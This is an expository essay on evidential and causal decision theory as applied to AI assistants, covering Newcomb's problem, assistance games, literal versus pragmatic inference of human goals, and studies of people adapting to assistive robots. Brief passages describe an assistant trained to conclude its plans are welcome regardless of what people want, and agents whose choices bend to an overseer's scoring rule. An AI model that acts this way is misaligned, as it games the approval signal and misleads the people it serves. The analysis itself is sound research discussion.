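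P(s | a, t) = P(s | t)

Suppose 80 per cent of hosts and 20 per cent of healthy agents feel the urge, and the parasite affects behaviour only through this urge. An agent that feels the urge should put its chance of infection at 0.8 whether or not it pets the kitten. Petting is then worth −7 and not petting −8. For an agent without the urge, the values are −1 and −2. Petting is better by 1 in both cases, so the evidential formula now gives the causal answer.

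Eells and Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, thought the same would happen in Newcomb's problem once the agent knew its own final beliefs and desires. Brian Skyrms showed that the agent might never gain that knowledge. He modelled deliberation as a gradual change in the agent's probability of taking both boxes, which rises when two boxes look better and falls when one does. He also assumed that the link between the choice and the million weakens as the agent becomes sure of what it will do. With the standard payoffs, one box looks better as long as the million is over 0.001 more probable if the agent takes one box than if it takes both. An undecided agent therefore becomes more likely to take one box, which weakens the link until the difference in probability is exactly 0.001. The options then look equally good, and the agent stops deliberating while it is still inclined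 to take one box.

Huttegger's model removes this sticking point because the agent keeps learning about its own inclinations even when the options look equally good, so the link keeps weakening. Once it drops below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and the agent ends up certain that it will take both. According to Huttegger, the two theories then conflict only if the agent thinks something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences what it does.

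This exception may cover a lot of agents. With Newcomb's payoffs, the disagreement would remain if a hidden influence were strong enough to leave a link just above 0.001. David Lewis had objected that decision theory should also guide people who can't tell exactly how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory, and that how well real agents can follow it is a separate matter. That is reasonable in a debate about ideal rationality, but the designer of an assistant also has to consider what real agents can do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine programmers who know a program's inner workings well enough to predict its choices with 90 per cent accuracy.

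They also describe a case of blackmail that they say the tickle defence can't handle. A trading program believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who has read the program's code and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher sends a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. The message explains all this. An evidential reasoner that receives the message pays, because paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one. It therefore gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a program that always refuses.

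### Predicting a choice while making it

Skyrms and Huttegger both assume that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts while it is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied this. One of their arguments is that betting odds are a poor measure of such probabilities. We can usually measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the odds they would accept on it. But someone who bets that they will raise their arm can win by raising it, so their willingness to bet shows how much they would like the money but little about what they expected to do. Levi also argued that rational agents who could predict themselves would be certain not to take any inferior option, which would leave them nothing to deliberate about.

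James Joyce and Alan Hájek defend self-prediction. Hájek replies that the betting argument exposes a weakness in using bets to measure beliefs, and that the beliefs themselves may be sound. Joyce allows agents to have beliefs about their own acts but treats these beliefs as unusual, because a decision can make them true.

Huw Price's position builds on a remark by Frank Ramsey that, for the person making a choice, the choice has no bearing on the past, although other people, and the same person later, can treat it as a sign of the past. If Ramsey was right, an agent doesn't need to notice any tickle, because its present choice gives it no evidence about the parasite or the boxes. Huttegger's claim is weaker, since it depends on how well agents understand what moves them.

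Programmers run into a version of this dispute. A program can't condition on an action to which it assigns probability zero, so Everitt and colleagues require the program's model to give every action some chance. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays disturbed its circuits. If it conditions on taking the better action, it concludes that it has probably been damaged and should pay to have itself reset. The better action then looks worse, even though taking it wouldn't cause the damage.

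The probabilities a language model gives to its own next words are built-in self-predictions. They describe the model's tendencies. Whether they also reveal anything about the user depends on what produced those tendencies.

### Good news from cold water

People sometimes choose actions because of what those actions would indicate. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. The experimenters then told them that exercise changes people's tolerance of cold, and that the direction of the change reveals whether they have a healthy heart and a long life ahead. They told some participants that greater tolerance was a good sign and others that it was a bad one. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, add that participants saw charts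 of lifespans for the two types of heart. The participants then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and put their arm back in the water.

Most participants' tolerance changed in whichever direction they had heard was healthy. Holding an arm in water for longer can't repair a heart, so on a causal view they had no reason to change. By trying to get a good result, they also spoiled the test, since their times now reflected what they hoped to find out. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe such behaviour with a formula close to the evidential one:

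Total value of x = u(x, h) + λ × Σ v(h′) × P(h′ | x)

Here x is the time in the water, h is the person's actual condition, and u is how pleasant or unpleasant that time is. The sum is the value of the news, where v(h′) is how good or bad it would feel to learn of condition h′. The weight λ sets how much the news matters. When λ is zero, the person cares only about how the water feels.

Most participants denied that they had tried to change their times. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed this but also unconsciously believed that they had tried. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, replies that the wish for a healthy heart could have changed their behaviour without any hidden belief. Either way, these participants treated something they were doing as something they had merely observed. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue from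 four experiments that people can do this only when it is unclear how much they control the result.

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment is harder to dismiss as self-deception. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide elections. Under one theory, participants could imagine that if they voted, like-minded people would vote too. Participants given that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both theories. But like-minded people often decide in similar ways, so one person's decision to vote may be real evidence that the others will vote, even if it doesn't cause them to.

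### What an assistant can learn from itself

In the kitchen, the assistant starts out 60% confident that the person wants tea. What it can learn from its own choice to pour tea depends on how it made that choice.

Suppose the assistant always pours tea if it finds the tea tin, and the person knows this. Someone who wants coffee hides the tin the night before with probability 0.7, and someone who wants tea puts it out of sight with probability 0.1. In the morning the assistant finds the tin. With priors of 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, the weights are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for tea and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for coffee, so the assistant's belief that the person wants tea should rise to 0.82. The assistant needs to know its own policy to interpret the tin, because a person who expected the assistant to make coffee anyway would have had no reason to hide the tea. But the evidence is finding the tin, which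 happens before the assistant pours. Pouring tea adds no further evidence, and if the assistant poured coffee on a whim, the tin would still be evidence that the person wants tea.

If the assistant couldn't see what the person had done, it could learn nothing about the goal from its policy alone, since it follows the same policy for everyone. It could still learn something about the kitchen, because a person who expects tea may have bought milk. The assistant can therefore reasonably guess from its own habits that there is milk in the fridge. This part of the example resembles Newcomb's problem.

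An inclination can carry information in a different way. Suppose developers trained the assistant on this person's past choices, and the training left it with a tendency but no record of those choices that it could read. Among assistants trained for people who want tea, 80 per cent end up inclined to pour tea, compared with 30 per cent of those trained for people who want coffee. When the assistant notices the inclination, its probability that the person wants tea should rise to 0.48/0.60, or 0.80. The inclination is a tickle, and acting on it adds no further evidence. If the assistant also counted the pouring as a second piece of evidence of equal strength, it would wrongly arrive at 0.91.

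| Why the assistant pours tea | What carries information about the goal | Correct belief in tea |
|---|---|---|
| The person expected it to and left the tin out | The tin, interpreted in light of the policy | 0.82 |
| Training on this person's choices inclined it to | The inclination | 0.80 |
| Training on other people's choices inclined it to | Nothing beyond the starting belief | 0.60 |
| It guessed | Nothing | 0.60 |

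An assistant might justify its plan by arguing, "I was built to help, and I am inclined to do this, so it must be wanted." This argument works only if the assistant's inclination would probably have been different if this person had wanted something else. An assistant trained on the general public would be inclined to make tea in every kitchen, so its inclination can't distinguish one person's wishes from another's. If its starting belief of 0.6 came from the same training, also updating on the inclination would count that evidence twice.

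Even a well-founded inclination doesn't justify the word "must", because what the person does now should easily override what training suggested. In the example, the inclination favours tea by 8 to 3. If the person then leaves the cup, that counts against tea by 8 to 1, and the assistant's belief that the person wants tea should fall from 0.80 to 0.33.

"Built to help" also describes what the developers intended. If they trained the assistant on which cups people finished, it would have learned to serve tea to many people who wanted coffee, because six in ten people who want coffee drink the tea anyway. And if training rewarded an assistant for concluding that its plans were welcome, it could learn to conclude this whatever people wanted, just as participants in the cold-water experiment produced healthy results whatever the state of their hearts.

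### One action or a whole policy

An agent that acts repeatedly could treat its next action as evidence, or its entire plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues show that the two approaches can lead to different decisions. In their example, the agent may have the parasite and can pay a doctor 4 to remove it. If it doesn't see the doctor, it may later meet a kitten.

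An agent that considers only its next action learns nothing about its health from staying at home. It values staying at home at −4.3 and seeing the doctor at −4, so it goes to the doctor. An agent that considers its whole policy notices that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, and takes this as a sign of health. Its belief that it is infected falls from 50 to 35 per cent before it has met any kitten. It now values staying at home at −3.5, so it skips the doctor. But imagining how it would treat a kitten hasn't changed its health. Half of such agents are infected, so on average these agents lose 5 by staying at home.

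An assistant would make the same mistake if it reasoned that, because it is the kind of system that would never serve an unwanted drink, the drink it plans to serve is probably wanted. Causal reasoners can't make this mistake. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on one action or on the whole policy makes no difference for causal reasoners.

Their causal agent does treat its past actions as evidence, though. After petting a kitten, it would raise its belief that it has the parasite from 0.5 to 0.8. That makes sense if the parasite helped cause the petting. But if the agent petted the kitten because it had calculated that −4 is better than −5, a healthy agent would have done the same, so the update is self-delusion. The rule from Ortega and colleagues avoids this error by treating past actions as interventions too, but it would also ignore a real influence of the parasite unless the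 agent recorded the urge as an observation.

Evidential reasoners can also have a motive to avoid information. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and it expects $501,000. If it doesn't look, it takes one box and expects $990,000. It therefore prefers not to look, even though looking is free.

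### Policies that survive learning

Most learning programs don't follow an explicit decision theory. A common type keeps a running estimate of how much reward follows each action and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what these value-based learners do when people respond to their policy as well as to their individual actions.

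They prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided it tries every action often enough and its estimates become accurate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. If some other action were better under the current policy, the learner would eventually learn this and switch, so it would not have settled. Philosophers had proposed a similar condition as a test of rational choice.

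Their small version of Newcomb's problem shows how this can go wrong. Let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. Taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, so at any given p the learner moves towards taking both. But the policy's overall average reward is 5 + 5p, so always taking one box earns 10, while always taking both, the only ratifiable policy of the two, earns 5.

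In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in whichever of two cities the agent is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimated value can't do that, so it never settles and keeps switching between the cities. But a learner that stops exploring can settle on taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because it never gathers enough evidence about taking both.

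Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If the car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which, careful days would probably look better. But once drivers learn that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often. The daily comparison can't detect this, because it measures the effects of each driving style while other drivers' expectations stay the same. An assistant that learns one action at a time will likewise miss how people respond to knowing its habits.

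A designer can take these reactions into account by choosing the policy before people form their expectations. Everitt and colleagues give a causal reasoner a similar opportunity. Before the prediction, it can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. It signs the contract, takes one box and ends up with $700,000, instead of the $501,000 it would have expected without the contract.

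### When an overseer scores the choice

Developers often train an agent to earn a high score from an overseer, who may be a person or another program. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that the agent then uses one decision theory to pursue a high score, and the overseer uses a second to work out the score.

Whether the agent's or the overseer's decision theory shapes the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees. If the overseer sees the money from the boxes, it bases the score on that amount, and the agent uses its own theory to decide how to get the most money. If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, it has to estimate what that choice was worth. An evidential overseer would give a higher score for taking one box, while a causal overseer would give a higher score for taking both. The agent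 does whatever scores best, so its choice follows the overseer's theory. Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's judgement to determine the agent's choice should have the overseer score actions before seeing the results, although these scores will be less accurate. If the overseer uses both kinds of information, Oesterheld advises designers to align both theories.

An assistant could therefore behave as if it were deluded even if its own reasoning were sound. Suppose an overseer awards a point for the right drink but sees only which drink the assistant pours. If the overseer interprets the pouring as the knowledgeable butler's choice, the expected score is 0.97 for tea and 0.93 for coffee. If the overseer treats it as a guess, the scores are 0.60 and 0.40. Now suppose the assistant could ask the person first, which would guarantee the right drink but deduct a tenth of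 a point, for a score of 0.90. Asking would score higher than pouring either drink unasked if the overseer treated the pouring as a guess, but lower if the overseer interpreted it as the butler's choice.

### Reading a person through the wrong theory

An assistant makes the opposite error when it watches a person choose and assumes the wrong decision theory for them. *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* describes a simple learner watching someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The learner assumes that people consider only what their actions cause, so when this person leaves $1,000 behind, it concludes that they dislike money.

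Under the noisily rational model, the same choice can support opposite conclusions about what a person values, depending on how the learner assumes the person reasons. Suppose the learner compares someone who values each extra $1,000 at 1 with someone who values it at −1, and sets β at 1. If the learner assumes the person reasons causally, taking one box is evidence, by about 2.7 to 1, that the person dislikes money. If it assumes the person reasons evidentially and the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, the expected payoff from taking one box is $799,000 higher than from taking both, so the choice is overwhelming evidence that the person likes money.

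Giving the person more options doesn't necessarily fix this. If they could also have walked away, the learner can rule out a pure dislike of money, but it still can't explain why someone who wants as much money as possible would leave the $1,000. It also can't safely assume that everyone reasons evidentially, because it would then misread the people who don't. It could try to infer each person's decision theory along with their goals, but a single choice usually fits several combinations of the two. According to a comment on the post, any wrong model of how people choose causes the same problem. For example, a learner that doesn't account for people underestimating how long tasks take might conclude that they enjoy missing deadlines.

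The cold-water experiment suggests one way to separate goals from methods of choosing. Both groups did the same exercise but heard opposite stories about healthy hearts, and one group then kept their arms in the water longer than before while the other pulled them out sooner. A wish for good news can explain both changes, but exercise can't. An observer who saw only the group that stayed in longer might instead conclude that exercise had made the cold less unpleasant.

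## What does a person's response to the assistant reveal?

So far, the kitchen assistant has assumed that someone who wants tea reaches for the tin with probability 0.9, and someone who wants coffee does so with probability 0.2. Those figures apply to a person who isn't thinking about the assistant. If the person knows that the assistant is watching and will make a drink based on what it sees, they have another reason to reach or hold back, so the same movement is stronger or weaker evidence of what they want. To infer what the person wants, the assistant must therefore also infer what they expect it to do.

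### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistance game with these parts:

- a set of states S, which describe the world at each moment (which drinks are on the table, for example);
- a set of actions for the person, A^H, and another for the assistant, A^R;
- the probability T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible goal parameters, and a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ);
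- starting probabilities P₀(s, θ), which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Only the person sees θ, which stays the same throughout. At each step both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. This gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although the definition mentions neither. (It also gives the assistant a reason to provoke revealing responses, which the person may not welcome.)

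A solution is a pair of policies that earns the highest expected total reward. In most cooperative games with private information, such pairs are extremely hard to find, because each player may have to remember everything that has happened to guess what the other knows. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, which the person knows and the assistant doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player problem into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. The person applies the rule to the true θ. Because the coordinator knows the rule, it can use Bayes' theorem to update its beliefs about θ after seeing the person's action.

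The past then matters only through the current state and the coordinator's probabilities for θ. The assistant sees everything the coordinator sees, so it assigns the same probabilities. It can play optimally by tracking only the state and those probabilities.

This works because the assistant knows which rule the person is following. The proof assumes that the players agree on their policies before the person learns θ, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such an agreement infeasible with real people. Without one, the assistant has to guess the rule, and a wrong guess makes its belief about θ wrong.

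### What the person expects next

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, build the person's expectations into the noisily rational model:

P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

Here b is the assistant's current belief, a^R is the action the person can see it starting, and Q is the reward the pair can expect from that point on. The problem is circular because Q depends on what the assistant will do after interpreting the person's action, and the right interpretation depends on which actions have a high Q. Fisac and colleagues look for a way for the person to act and a way for the assistant to interpret those actions that are consistent with each other, and calculate both backwards from the last step.

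One round of this reasoning changes the kitchen example. Suppose the assistant will watch the person and then make the drink it thinks they want, which is tea if they reach for the tin and coffee if they don't. Suppose also that, with β at 1, getting the right drink instead of the wrong one is worth 2 to the person. Adding this to the earlier value gaps raises the probability that a tea-wanter reaches for the tin from 0.9 to 0.985, and lowers a coffee-wanter's from 0.2 to 0.03. A reach should now raise the assistant's belief in tea to 0.98 instead of 0.87. But if the person doesn't know the assistant is watching, 0.98 is overconfident and the belief should still be 0.87.

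The literature calls a person who chooses actions partly to inform the assistant pedagogic, and an assistant that interprets them this way pragmatic. A literal assistant interprets every action as if the person were alone. Fisac and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated kitchen, where a robot helped cook one of four recipes without being told which. With the person's reliability, β, set to 5, a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time. A person who ignored the robot's uncertainty and a literal robot did so 46 per cent of the time. With a much less reliable person (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. In one of their examples, the decisive clue was that the person paused, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach.

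The simulated people behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed, so these figures show the gain when that assumption holds. Even then, the players may settle on different codes. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a blue button and a red button who wants a robot to fetch a blue or a red object. The blue button can mean the blue object or the red one, and either code works if both players follow it. People usually converge on the more obvious code, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer it.

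### Teaching and demonstrating

A person's actions can be informative even to a robot that interprets them literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

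Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more than the other product. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A literal robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so it acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each product instead, their own items are worth 1.00, a loss of 0.02. But the robot then concludes that the two products are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

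With this robot, the person does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), while an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. So expert demonstrations are not always the best response to a robot that expects them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that experienced users will have reason to depart from them.

Their experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration. A simulated person steered a robot round a grid for the first half of each run. The robot then started from a random square and acted on what it had learned. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher accepted less reward to visit several good areas, and chose its path to match the features that a literal robot would expect to see under the true reward function.

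Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after being taught than after watching the expert, and its estimate was closer to the truth by two other measures. The differences were far too large to be due to chance (F > 962 on every measure). Because an algorithm did the teaching, the experiment shows that teaching helps the robot learn but does not show whether people teach this way.

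The teacher did best when the robot expected a moderately reliable person. A robot learns nothing from any path if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, the teacher has no way to distinguish between the many reward functions that lead to the same perfect path.

### A ceiling on literal inference

Sometimes a literal robot leaves the person no way to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explains why with a ladder of four players, each of whom reasons about the one before:

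- The solitary person pursues the goal as if there were no robot.
- The literal robot updates its belief as if it were watching the solitary person.
- The pedagogic person predicts how the literal robot will respond to each action, and chooses with that response in mind.
- The pragmatic robot updates its belief as if it were watching the pedagogic person.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third, then the robot adds the fourth. A squat shape needs both new blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

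Let b be the robot's starting belief that the person wants the squat shape. A perfectly rational solitary person who wants it always puts their block at the side. One who wants the tall shape does this only half the time, because either order works. If the person puts their block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the squat shape becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

This is the maximum, and assuming that the person is more rational can't raise it, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality. If b is below one third, the maximum is below one half, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and completes it by putting its own block on top. The person can't prevent this by putting their block on top instead, because the robot then adds the side block and the result is the same. If the robot starts with more than two thirds belief in the wrong shape, no move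 by the person will correct it.

The ceiling doesn't apply to a pragmatic robot, because the pedagogic person chooses the order of the blocks to show which shape they want. Someone who wants the tall shape could start at the side, but a literal robot that sometimes errs might then infer that they want the squat one, so starting on top is safer. The pragmatic robot therefore interprets a side block as "squat" and a top block as "tall". If the person is perfectly rational, its belief in the squat shape goes to 1 after a side block, whatever it believed before.

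The paper tests this by calculation, without human participants. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.01 in the squat shape, a literal robot's belief can rise to at most 0.02. A pragmatic robot can become almost certain of it, but this depends heavily on how reliable the person is. The table applies the paper's formulas to a starting belief of 0.2. Each correctly placed block earns one point, each wrong one loses a point, and the literal robot that the person imagines has a β of 1.

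| How the robot reads a side block | Belief in the squat shape |
|---|---|
| Literally, with a perfectly rational person | 0.33 |
| Pragmatically, with the person's β at 1 | 0.31 |
| Pragmatically, with the person's β at 3 | 0.53 |
| Pragmatically, with the person's β at 10 | 0.95 |

Pragmatic reading doesn't help this robot if the person is noisy. The signal also weakens as the imagined literal robot makes fewer mistakes, because a person who wants the tall shape then risks less by starting at the side. When the starting belief is below one third, the β the person needs grows exponentially with the robot's β.

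In games like this one, a single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution, and the robot needs about as little computation to find it as if it already knew the goal. The paper proves this for games in which every goal has its own signalling action and the person gives up nothing by signalling. The paperclip game is not one of these, since the person had to give up 0.02 to signal.

### People who aren't teaching

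The inference that helps a robot understand the squat-builder can mislead it about someone who is simply building. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a person who shows a robot a route and takes the pavement. If the robot starts at even odds on whether the grass is forbidden and reads the route literally, its belief that the grass is forbidden rises to two thirds, because someone allowed on the grass would still take the pavement half the time. A pragmatic robot assumes the person is teaching, and a teacher allowed on the grass would have walked on it to show that. It therefore becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was just walking.

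The arithmetic is the same as for the side block, so the block example can show how much each kind of mistake hurts performance. Suppose four in five people want the tall shape, the robot knows this, and everyone is perfectly rational. The table shows how often the pair builds the right shape.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who isn't teaching | 80% | 60% |
| Person who is teaching | 80% | 100% |

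The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right for the four in five people who want that shape. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone who is teaching. But of the people who want the tall shape and aren't teaching, half start at the side, and the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape for them.

Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game with a shared payoff:

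teacher with pragmatic robot ≥ teacher with literal robot ≥ non-teacher with literal robot ≥ non-teacher with pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as the literal robot does. With a literal robot, teaching is by definition at least as good as not teaching. The literal robot is the best possible partner for someone who isn't teaching. So, of the two cases where the robot's model of the person is wrong, the literal robot with a teacher always does at least as well as the pragmatic robot with a non-teacher.

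In the block example, the two robots do equally well if half the people teach. If only one person in a hundred wanted the squat shape, 98 per cent of people would have to teach before the pragmatic robot did better.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people in an earlier experiment. The participants crossed a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. One group played only for their own points. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would watch their moves and that they would also receive the learner's points. People in this group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles, as a teacher might.

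As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were, but this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot's model of teachers came from cognitive science, and its parameters were chosen to match these same people. Milli and Dragan found evidence that it struggled because some people teach more than others, and this variation hurts the pragmatic robot more than the literal one. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They also show that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse inferences, because an inference depends on the ratio between an action's probabilities under different goals. A model can improve its average predictions while getting those ratios wrong.

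*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* answers that pragmatic robots have an advantage even when their model of the person is wrong, because they respond more to what the person does. This reply leaves the original ranking unchanged but judges the robots by a different standard, how much control the person has over the result. The literal robot in the block example does badly by that standard because someone who wants the squat shape can never get it, even though the robot satisfies 80 per cent of people. With the pragmatic robot, everyone can get the shape they want if they know which move to make.

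Someone who wants the tall shape but starts at the side and gets a squat one from a pragmatic robot can start on top next time. Someone who wants the squat shape and has a literal robot has no other move to try. Pragmatic reading therefore looks more attractive for an assistant that one person uses every day than for one that serves strangers once. Milli and Dragan's data can't test this, because they ran their robots on recorded moves, so no participant could see a robot's mistake and respond to it.

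### How people adapt to help

People do respond when they can see what a machine is doing. Robots that share control with a person usually infer the person's goal from joystick movements, on the assumption that people steer the same way with or without help. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) tested this assumption with a game in which 24 people steered a fast, twitchy ball into bubbles. Players said that without help they improvised tactics such as moving along diagonals. When a program shared the steering, many aimed at whole groups of bubbles and left the details to it. When the program did all the steering and used their key presses only to guess the target, they pressed keys less of the time.

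In a second study, held in a public space, people used a robot arm to pick up a cup while the "assistance" pulled the arm towards the wrong targets. They still got the cup by steering against the pull. An assistant that ignored its own pull would misread these movements, because someone who pushes hard to the left may only be cancelling a pull to the right.

In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues used a screen to show people the probability that a robot gave to each possible target in half of the trials, without changing how the robot learned. Twenty-five people took part online, watching an arm start to move and choosing whether to intervene, and 10 used a gamepad with a real arm. Participants gave less input when they could see the probabilities. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people stop giving input when the robot is right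 and intervene when it is wrong.

They then changed the likelihood model to match. In the standard model, a person with goal θ prefers inputs with a low cost:

Cost = change in distance to θ + size of the input

In the new model, the size of the input is multiplied by b(θ), the robot's displayed belief in goal θ. Suppose the screen shows 0.7 for a fork and 0.3 for a spoon beside it, and the person pushes the arm one unit closer to both. In the standard model, the push has a cost of 0 under either goal, so the robot learns nothing from it. In the new model, the cost is −0.3 for the fork and −0.7 for the spoon. With β at 1, the push favours the spoon by about 1.5 to 1, and the robot's belief in the fork falls from 0.70 to 0.61. Someone who wanted the fork and could see that the robot already expected this would have had less reason to push.

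In a final study, 12 people used the robot arm to fetch seasoning, a drink and cutlery. They gave the fewest inputs with the new method in all three tasks and rated it highest. One of the other conditions had the same screen with the old model, so the screen alone can't explain the improvement. But the new method also gave the robot a growing share of control whenever the person let go of the stick, which may explain some of the reduction in inputs.

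Hoegerman and colleagues studied people's movements, but Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that expectations also affect the paired comparisons developers collect for reinforcement learning from human feedback. For example, a shortcut along a cliff is only a good choice for a driver who never slips, so a person who prefers the longer road may care a lot about safety or may doubt the driver's ability.

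To test this, the researchers showed one group a video of a self-driving car that drove well and another group a video of one that drifted between lanes and crashed. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. Those who had seen the crashes leaned more towards caution than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The comparison used 46 people per group, after the researchers excluded many for failing attention checks, and only the answers given with extreme confidence.

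The videos gave the participants no reason to value speed or safety differently, yet a program that ignored their beliefs about the car would infer different values for the two groups. An assistant also shapes people's beliefs about it by doing its job well or badly. Someone who stops choosing its bolder suggestions may trust it less after watching it fail, even though their goals haven't changed.

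Dandekar and colleagues also argue that a person giving such answers should hold a realistic belief about what the agent will be able to do after training. In a simulated grid with cliffs, they trained an agent that moved at random half the time. It averaged −7.4 points when the simulated labeller knew about the random moves, and −8.5 when the labeller assumed perfect control. But the accurate belief led to a worse score for an agent that moved at random a tenth of the time, giving 1.5 points compared with 3.1 when the labeller assumed perfect control.

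### What can now be computed

In *AssistanceZero*, the assistant helps a person build a house in the computer game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The plan is the person's goal, and there are roughly 10^400 possible plans. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each location can hold any of ten block types, including air. The players earn a point for every correct change and lose one for every wrong change.

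A standard reinforcement learning method failed to learn how to help a person build a house without knowing the plan. An assistant that doesn't know the plan places most of its first blocks wrongly, so the method soon learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before the assistant acts. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

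The choice of simulated person mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Models that chose actions to maximise reward, including one close to the noisily rational model, predicted real players badly. They finished about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42 per cent. Assistants that trained with these models did worst when paired with other simulated people. The researchers got the best results from a model that combined some planning with imitation of recordings of five people. Half of the recordings were made with a human helper present.

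In the final test, 16 people each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would often remove the others itself. The assistant could infer what the person wanted from that one broken block because it had placed the block itself.

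AssistanceZero finds the best assistant for one fixed model of a person, and it doesn't work out how people would change once they had got used to the result. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let both sides learn. In each of T rounds, the person has a goal, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then see their shared reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The measure of success is the regret

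α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight) − (total reward the players earned)

Both players have efficient algorithms when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Over T rounds, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to T^(1/2). Halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds at the slower rate and about four times as many at the faster one. The method works by having the person change their habits rarely while the assistant adapts quickly.

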